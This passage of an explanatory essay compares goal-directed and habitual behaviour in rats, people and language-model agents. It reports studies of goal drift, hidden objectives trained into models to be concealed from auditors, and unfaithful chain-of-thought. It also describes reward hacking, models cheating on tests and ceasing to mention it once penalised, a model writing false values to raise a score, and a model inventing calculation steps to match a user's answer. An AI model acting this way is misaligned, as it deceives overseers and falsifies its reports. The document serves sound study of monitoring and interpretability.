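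Experiments on these agents are easy to run but hard to interpret, because the text they learned from is full of people pursuing goals. A rat may stop pressing a lever once the food pellet it earns has been devalued. A language model, unlike the rat, has probably read about devaluation, so it might produce the same pattern by continuing a familiar kind of story. Schulz and Scheuber call this the *extrapolation explanation* in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026).

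In one experiment, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and as less anxious after reading a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4's scores therefore can't be used to tell whether it was in a state resembling anxiety or was writing what usually follows such texts.

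A model that extrapolates from text can still represent a goal. To continue a story about someone who wants to cut emissions, it may have to represent that outcome and work out what would lead to it. Whether it does so depends on how it computes the continuation.

### Ability and effort

An agent can miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by first measuring how well a model performs each part of a task by itself. They define goal-directedness as

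GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

Here R_actual is the agent's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_able is what the agent would achieve if it fully used its measured abilities. Unlike this measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness does not adjust for the agent's ability.

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, and an agent that estimates heights as well as this one should average 16.8. If its towers average 16.2, it has gained 1.2 centimetres over random out of an expected 1.8, so it scores about 0.67. A less able agent that could average at most 16.2 would score 1 for the same towers.

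The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
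| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All of the above |

Each measurement of a block had a random error of about 10% of the block's height, but the agent could take any number of measurements. For an eight-centimetre block, a single reading is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of four readings by 0.4.

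Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the gap was too small to be sure. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers.

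Longer conversations did not fully explain the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when the team led them through the same parts one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to organise the task themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model.

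It is less clear that the models fall short because they lack effort. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and Everitt and colleagues note that this may conflict with careful measuring. A model may also underestimate the accuracy a larger task needs. If a model is careless on the separate parts as well, the method rates its ability too low and gives it too high a score. The team tested these models in March and April 2025, and current models are far more capable.

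### Staying with a goal

An agent may stop pursuing its assigned goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this *goal drift* in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and its choice of stocks could serve only one of these goals. News reports and emails then put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, without ordering it to switch. The drift score is the proportion of the available money that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal when there is no pressure, minus the proportion when there is. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

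Given a plain statement of the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when told to maximise profits and by 0.25 to 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift substantially.

Another version was harder because the agent had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell the ones it already had.

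Arike's team looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of the first phase. When they replaced it with a single symbol repeated to the same length, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. The agents seemed to be copying their earlier behaviour, even when it was nonsense. The team considers this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

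When a language-model agent copies its own past actions, its behavior resembles a habit built by repetition alone, as in the theory of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig. But the repetition is in the text the model reads and doesn't change its weights, so the "habit" is gone when someone starts a new conversation.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All showed essentially no drift in 30 rounds of pressure. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test.

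After the longest temporary phase, most models that took over recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell the old shares, even though their instructions required them to. In a second simulation, where agents prioritised patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well from a bad start, so inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

One of the team's tests is close to a devaluation test. After the agent had pursued profits for 15 rounds, the researchers rewrote its instructions to make minimising emissions its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that writes out its reasoning before acting. The models that persisted may have been copying their earlier actions, but they may also have taken the 15 rounds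 of profit-seeking as evidence of what the user wanted.

An agent that reorders its priorities after learning something new may be serving its goal better rather than drifting from it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed way to distinguish such adaptation from drift.

### Maps and plans in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and probed its internal activity. The model received a grid as text, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with symbols for walls, its own position and a goal square. It wrote some reasoning before choosing each move.

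The agent made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against the agent using simple rules, such as a preference for moving right.

The team then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, the agent took the one with the key 67% of the time.

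Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training text. The prompt also explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, so the agent may have been following an instruction that no longer applied. Either way, it resembles the agent that collected more keys than it needed to open its chests, although it had not learned to seek keys through rewards in the game.

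The researchers looked for a map of the grid inside the model by recording its activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They used probes to predict what was in a square from this activity and the square's coordinates. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% for 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was right 39.1% of the time on those grids. The resulting maps usually marked the true goal square as the goal, but they also marked some of its neighbours and showed walls poorly. The most likely goal square was on average less than two steps from the real one.

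The gap between the probes means the information isn't available in a simple form. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because a probe with a hidden layer can compute more of the answer itself than the tiny probes for Sokoban plans could.

Next, the team checked whether the agent's wrong moves in the real grid would have been right on its decoded map. On average, 58% would have been. An agent pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of where things are could make such moves. But in open space two of the four possible moves usually lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often be right on an inaccurate map by chance.

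Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87% were right in the real grid for the smallest grids and 61% for the largest. Together with the overall error rates, these figures imply that roughly 9% of all moves in the smallest grids were right only in the real grid, and about 1% were right only on the decoded map. In the largest grids, both shares were about 13%. The model therefore had information about the grid that the decoded map lacked, and some apparent errors in its "beliefs" may be errors of the probe.

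The researchers got a better match when they counted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but accepting more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

A further probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once:

| What the probe has to get right | Activity before reasoning | Activity after reasoning | Random guessing |
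|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The accuracy of decoding the map also fell after reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. The team suggests that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider layout towards the next move.

These predictions are weaker evidence of a plan than the Sokoban results. If the model's activity shows that the goal is to the north-east, a probe could use that to predict several moves north and east, even if the model had planned none of them. Random guessing is also easy to beat, because a sensible route rarely doubles back. The agent reasons afresh before every move, so it can do well without choosing a whole route in advance.

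### Editing the activity

To test whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. They chose pairs of grids that required different moves and on which the model chose correctly before any editing. In 456 attempts at single layers, the edit never changed the model's move, even when they edited the activity for the grid squares themselves.

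Replacing the activity in all layers at once changed the model's move only when the replaced activity was at the grid's symbols or at the symbol just before the answer. Replacing it at the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing it at the symbol before the answer is close to giving the model a different answer, so neither edit isolates the map that the probe decoded.

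The study therefore gives good evidence that the model carries information about the goal's position, but no evidence that this information guides its moves, which it must do to count as a representation. The information may still guide them, because the model may store the goal's position in many layers, so that the unedited layers make up for the edited one. The model can also look back at the original grid while it reasons. But it remains a hypothesis that the model represents where its goal is and acts on it, whereas editing a single number redirected the agent that looked for cheese.

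*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studied a pattern of activity that tracks *valence* (how good or bad something is) in another model, Qwen3-4B. The model announces different next actions after a good outcome in a maze than after a bad one. Removing the pattern at three layers shrank this difference by 19.3% in a copy that had been through reward training in mazes, and by a negligible 1.8% in the original model. Training therefore seems to have given the pattern some influence on action, though about four-fifths of the difference remained in the trained copy without it.

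### Devaluing an outcome for a language model

None of these experiments shows whether an agent acts because of an outcome's current value. Schulz and Scheuber describe how to adapt outcome devaluation to test this. They aim to compare theories of compulsive behaviour in people, but the design would work for any agent that learns from rewards.

Suppose an agent sees one of two signals and has to answer with the right command. One command earns blue tokens and the other earns red ones. The experimenters train one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, then make the blue tokens worthless. They can tell the agent this in words or let it find out in a separate phase in which blue tokens bring no reward. The original signals and commands should be absent from that phase, just as the lever is absent from the same phase of the rat experiments. Finally, the agent sees the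 signals again and receives no feedback.

If the agent keeps issuing the command for blue tokens, the cause could again be either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. Schulz and Scheuber set out what each explanation predicts:

| Why the agent persists | Effect of longer training | Knowledge of which response earns what | Effect of silencing the link from signal to response |
|---|---|---|---|
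| Weak goal-directed control | None, since it persists after brief training too | Impaired | It still persists |
| Strong habit | It persists only after long training | Intact | It stops |

The first two columns can't settle the matter for a language model. Psychology textbooks describe how long practice produces habits that persist after their outcome loses its value, and a model trained on them may reproduce this pattern. When a devaluation is announced, an agent may also stop only because it interprets the announcement as an instruction.

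Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a *told copy*, which is the model before training, with a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the description is enough to produce the pattern. If it doesn't, but can use such descriptions in other tasks, then training has added something that the description did not.

Silencing is the most informative step. The agent reads exactly the same text before and after, so the text cannot explain a change in its behaviour. However, it is difficult to find something to silence. The simulated characters of Bao and colleagues have separate scores for value and habit only because their programmers put them there. An ordinary language model may not have separate components, and the failed edits in the grid world show that even information a probe can read may be hard to control.

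No one appears to have published the full experiment yet, but similar ones exist. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changes, without warning, which of an agent's tools work, which is like moving the pellets to the other hatch. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), identical copies of a model play a two-button game and get the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depend on its answers. This varies the link between action and outcome, as contingency degradation does. Schulz and Scheuber report that in their experiment of this kind, the copy with control later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. They did not run a told copy.

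The kind of reward used in training may also affect how far ahead an agent plans. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained a small language model to choose between tools. The model's choices resembled those of a planner that considers all the remaining steps when the reward depended on the final outcome, but resembled a rule that looks only one step ahead when each step was rewarded separately. A devaluation experiment could therefore give different results for two agents that had learned the same task from different rewards.

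### Looking for goals acquired in training

Training can also give a model a goal that is not in its instructions. Researchers practise finding such goals in *auditing games*, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and others try to identify it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to conceal this objective. Reward models are programs that grade answers during training. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of four auditing teams found the objective.

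Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for an AI agent to audit. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russian interests. The researchers implanted the behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

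Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many text openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or changed internal activity had mixed effects, depending on the model. Steering the suspect towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the suspect then admitted to faults it didn't have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise reports no clear gains for AI investigators from current tools of this kind.

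Success also depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from conversations. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, it is therefore uncertain whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours would also find ones that arose by themselves.

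Asking a model directly is unreliable even when it has nothing to hide. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Sheshadri's team made most of their suspects. The model had no implanted objective, but it gave false confessions on four of the questions, including that it had a hidden goal. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that ordinary models also invent a goal when the prompt claims they have one, but the goal is usually vague and changes from answer to answer. Consistent answers across separate conversations are therefore better evidence than any single confession.

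Auditors can also correctly name a behaviour without finding a goal. Some of the 14 behaviours are processes, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Others involve an outcome, such as getting the user emotionally attached, but an auditor can succeed without showing that the model represents that outcome.

Editing a model's internal activity doesn't automatically settle this either. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models that had learned to promote an invented dessert brand or one of two eccentric causes. Suppressing a pattern of activity specific to each objective eliminated the behaviour. The patterns clearly helped to cause the promotion, but the one for the dessert brand, for example, might have represented the dessert as a topic rather than the aim of getting people to buy it.

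A test modeled on the cross maze could separate these possibilities. Auditors could have a model suspected of seeking users' attachment talk to a user who withdraws from warmth and grows attached to people who are a little distant. A model that pursues attachment should become more distant, while one that has only learned affectionate phrases should keep using them.

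## What the distinction shows about reasoning

Auditors need tests like this partly because agents can't reliably explain themselves. An agent may plan towards an aim without being able to say how, or give a convincing account of a plan it never made. Whether the aim shapes the steps is therefore a separate question from whether the agent can report them. Experiments on rats can only help answer the first, because rats can't describe their plans.

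### Rats at a fork

A rat that is still learning a maze often stops at a junction and turns its head towards one arm and then the other before moving on. Psychologists in the 1930s, including Tolman, called this *vicarious trial and error*, because the rat seemed to be trying out the routes without running them. The behaviour becomes rarer as the route becomes habitual.

In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, Johnson and Redish (2007) found brain activity that fits this interpretation. Many neurons in the hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Researchers who record enough of them at once can estimate from moment to moment which place the activity represents, usually the rat's own location. When rats paused at a choice point, the represented place moved ahead of them, first down one arm and then down the other.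 The activity swept forwards more than backwards, so it was not just a memory of the path the rat had taken. As the rats repeated the route, the sweeps shifted towards the arm the rats were about to enter, and eventually the activity mostly represented the rat's actual location.

A sweep represents a path but not what is at the end of it. Van der Meer and Redish (2009) recorded neurons in the ventral striatum that fire when a rat receives a reward, and some of them also fired at the choice point, where there was no reward. Together with the sweeps, this firing looks like model-based control.

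Other findings complicate this account. Kay and colleagues (2020) found that hippocampal activity could switch between two possible paths about eight times a second while rats were running, so this switching does not require the rat to pause. Carey, Tanaka and van der Meer (2019) had rats choose between food and water, and kept them short of food on some days and of water on others. The bursts of hippocampal activity they studied, which occur mostly when a rat is still, shifted towards the reward the rat was not short of. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the hippocampus were simply searching for whatever the rat wanted.

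The hippocampus seems to contribute to deliberation about places. Bett and colleagues (2012) found that intact rats looked back and forth more before they had located a reward than afterwards, while rats with a damaged hippocampus did not, and chose less accurately. This is weaker evidence than that from editing the Sokoban network's plans, because the experimenters did not redirect a sweep of hippocampal activity to see whether the rat would follow it.

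### What people say about their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are aware of the results of their thinking but not of the process, and that when asked to explain their behaviour, they give plausible theories about what usually causes it. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

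Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own behaviour were much like those of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that both groups relied on the same common theories. Agreement doesn't always show this, since two people can also agree because they are both right.

Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the experiments expected people to know something they could not observe. Researchers can see the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers, and a single shopper cannot tell what they would have chosen from a different arrangement. Newell and Shanks (2014) added that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and kept the latest pair when they noticed no difference. Position would then have mattered only through the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who denied choosing a pair for its position would have been partly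 right.

Johansson and colleagues (2005) avoided the problem of comparing groups by changing the outcome of an individual choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in about 13% of these trials. The figure was at most 26% even when it included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many of the others explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

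This failure, called *choice blindness*, shows that people can invent reasons without realising it. It doesn't show that they invent the reasons for choices they really made. But the explanations for switched and unswitched photographs were about equally detailed, emotional and confident, so a listener could not have used these qualities to tell which were invented.

Some methods of questioning produce better results. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped people describe in detail how they had made their choice. These people detected 80% of the switches. But the interview may have improved their memory of the face rather than their access to the process of choosing it.

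Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence. They studied how people choose between options with several attributes, such as the price and size of a home. From each person's choices, they inferred how much weight the person gave each attribute and what kind of rule the person followed, then compared this with the person's own description. Many people described their process accurately. They may have done better than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers because they were choosing deliberately, based on attributes they could name.

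It also helps to ask people what they are thinking while they work, rather than why they did something, because asking for an explanation can change how they reason. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that thinking aloud hardly affected how well people did a task, but having to explain themselves changed their performance.

Few of these experiments cast doubt on whether people know their aims. The shoppers knew they were trying to find the best stockings, and could have accurately answered Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?" But their account of how they chose one pair was wrong, or at least incomplete.

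### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers can also question language models and compare their answers with what happens inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how patterns of activity influenced one another in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation, then checked their conclusions by intervening on the original.

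In one test, a language model was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because it writes only one word or part of a word at a time, it could instead have started the line without any plan and looked for a rhyme at the end.

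When the team suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word in about 70% of cases. The intervention changed the intended ending, and the model changed the earlier words to suit it, so at least in this case the aim shaped the steps. Researchers have not yet reported an equivalent edit to a target in Sokoban.

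### Adding one way and explaining another

The same study traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the answer, and another determined its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

The model's explanation resembles those in Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The model gave the right result, then described a method that usually produces such results. It had learned to add during training and had separately learned how people explain addition, and nothing required the two to match.

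In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round the result down. It could not calculate the cosine. When the user said they had got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's answer. The model had worked backward from 4 to a cosine that would produce it, then presented that cosine as the first step of a calculation.

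The poem and the cosine problem both involve working backwards from an ending. In the poem, this is good planning. In the cosine problem, the written steps are supposed to be evidence for the answer, but the answer determined the steps. Someone reading the working would think the aim was to find the cosine, when it was to arrive at 4.

These are case studies of one small model from 2024, and Lindsey's team reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies therefore show that a model's written steps can misrepresent its computation, but not how often this happens.

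### Finding the words a model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is in a position to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the activity h at one layer would affect the activity at the last layer, either at the same point in the text or later. For small changes, a table of numbers called the Jacobian describes this effect. The team averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

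J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h]

A pattern may lead to a word in one text for reasons that apply only there. Averaging removes such special cases and leaves the pattern's general tendency to make the model say certain words. To read the activity at a given moment, the researchers calculate

softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the table the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for every *token* (a word or part of a word). The function norm rescales the activity, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are those the activity tends to make the model output, now or later.

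Each token has its own pattern of activity, called a *lens vector*. About 25 of these vectors are noticeably active at once in the middle layers. Combinations of a small number of lens vectors make up the *J-space*, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the lens, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers swapped the strengths of the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". For example, strengths of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" would become 1 and 5, with the rest of the activity unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

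In 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping that step for another produced the answer that matched the new step in 70% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer did, so the model seems to use the middle step before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" vector worked only because it contained a trace of the answer "8".

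The lens also confirmed the finding about verse. After a line ending in "night", the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". Replacing the planned word with "light" at the start of that line made the model write "the morning light" instead, so the word before the rhyme changed too.

In a test closer to the lever experiments, the model read a record of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the last result had made it happy or sad. The lens showed "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" in the J-space reversed the model's choice in both cases. The J-space therefore held a decision that controlled the model's action. But the prompt had named both strategies, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned to value the outcome.

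### Is this small part of the activity special?

A concept such as "China" affects far more of the model's activity than its lens vectors do. The team therefore measured the concept's whole pattern by other means, split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped each separately. In one task, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The other task used two-step questions.

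| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers | New answer to a two-step question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7% of the variation in the typical concept's pattern for the items, and about 10 to 15% for the two-step questions, but it had most of the effect. The last row shows that the rest of the pattern worked largely by changing the J-space further on.

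The model also used one vector for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, however, the standard swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form that does not match single words.

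### What fails when the words are removed

The swaps had no effect on some tasks. The researchers showed the model eight passages in different languages and, for a Spanish one, swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

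Experiments on line length gave a similar result. Language models track the length of a line to break it in the right place. While the model was only continuing a text, the count did not appear in the lens, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, the count appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the information both times, but the information entered the J-space only when the model had to report it or use it in a new way.

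The team then removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They spared words that the model was about to say, so that any failure would come from damaged reasoning rather than a blocked answer. In the heaviest version, which covered the most layers, some tasks survived and others did not:

| Little or no effect | Well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
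|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without answer options |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising a text |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Translating, and writing sonnets |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Two-step questions (close to zero) and decoding a simple cipher |

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the lost abilities as higher-order thinking and compares the remaining ones to skills that people perform automatically. The results in the table don't fit this division exactly. The model did worse on trivia questions, which need little reasoning, but not on multiple-choice questions about difficult subjects. Most of the tasks it could still do well require choosing or pointing to an answer, while most of those it could not require producing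 an answer that it first has to work out or recall.

Removing the J-space reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, written steps can be part of the computation, unlike the account of carrying the one.

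The lens also shows results better than it shows methods. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results of each step, 21, 42 and 49, reached the top of the list in successively later layers. These results don't show how the model added 4 and 17, which it could still do along parallel routes like those in the older model.

### The neuroscientists' reservations

The idea of a *global workspace* comes from neuroscience. The theory is that many specialised systems in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of these systems can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the findings a landmark but list several differences from the brain.

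In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which the neuroscientists call *ignition*. In their first draft, they objected that the study had not shown this. Gurnee's team then gave the model blends of two words, such as the names of two countries. Early layers represented both words in proportion to the blend, but from about a third of the way through the network, the activity settled on one or the other. The neuroscientists accept this as partial evidence of ignition.

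The capacity also looked too large, since people can hold only three or four items in mind. But many of the 25 active vectors overlap in meaning, and later analyses suggested about six separate ideas in total. Two other differences remain. The J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's processing, whereas the theory predicts specialised neurons in the brain. And activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while a language model passes activity through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache note that the series of layers, and the text the model reads back as it writes, could partly serve the same function as these loops.

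They also mention that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, which matters more for whether it is conscious than for whether it plans. Their remarks on self-knowledge are relevant to Claude's reports about itself. They write that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking and fails in many cases, such as choice blindness. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, and cite Claude's mistaken account of how it does addition, but they add that the evidence is still thin.

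One test links the J-space to self-control. The model read a passage that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip involving croissants and the Louvre. It then had to name either the concept or something else. Removing the concept's lens vector in early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to say the word when it was supposed to avoid it. People similarly fail to override a practised response when they have too little time.

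The result supports Dehaene and Naccache's own theory, and they exchanged drafts with the Anthropic team, so they are not neutral judges of it. The data have some outside confirmation from Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. He repeated some of the experiments on a model with public weights for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

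### How accurate is written reasoning?

Models now usually write a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how far developers can trust it. The researchers slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

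The researchers also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their written reasoning mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They had come to aim for the reward, while their reasoning described a search for the right answer.

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, so these results may understate how informative written reasoning usually is. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, argued that written reasoning is much more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. The mathematics problems that could still be solved after the J-space was removed support this distinction.

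Written reasoning can reveal a model's aim. *An AI's "thinking" text* (Naru News, 2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases where the model cheated by ending software tests early. A monitor that also read the chain of thought caught 95%. But when the researchers penalised another model for suspicious thoughts during training, it still cheated to some extent and stopped writing about it. If a model has been trained this way, a lack of suspicious thoughts is therefore poor evidence that it isn't cheating.

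### Reasoning that stays off the page

Written reasoning also becomes less informative as models need it less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The update also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

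OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what makes a model's chain of thought easier or harder to monitor. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some changes to the network's design also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. Neither ability proves that a model is hiding anything, but the researchers expect both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor.

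If a model writes in its reasoning that it will falsify a result and then does so, the reasoning is good evidence of its aim, especially if changing the text changes the action. But if the reasoning contains no such plan, the model may have had none, or it may not have needed to write it down.

Researchers are trying to fill this gap by reading models' internal activity. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file to improve a score it was supposed to earn, the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. Using this method, they found cases in which Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so.

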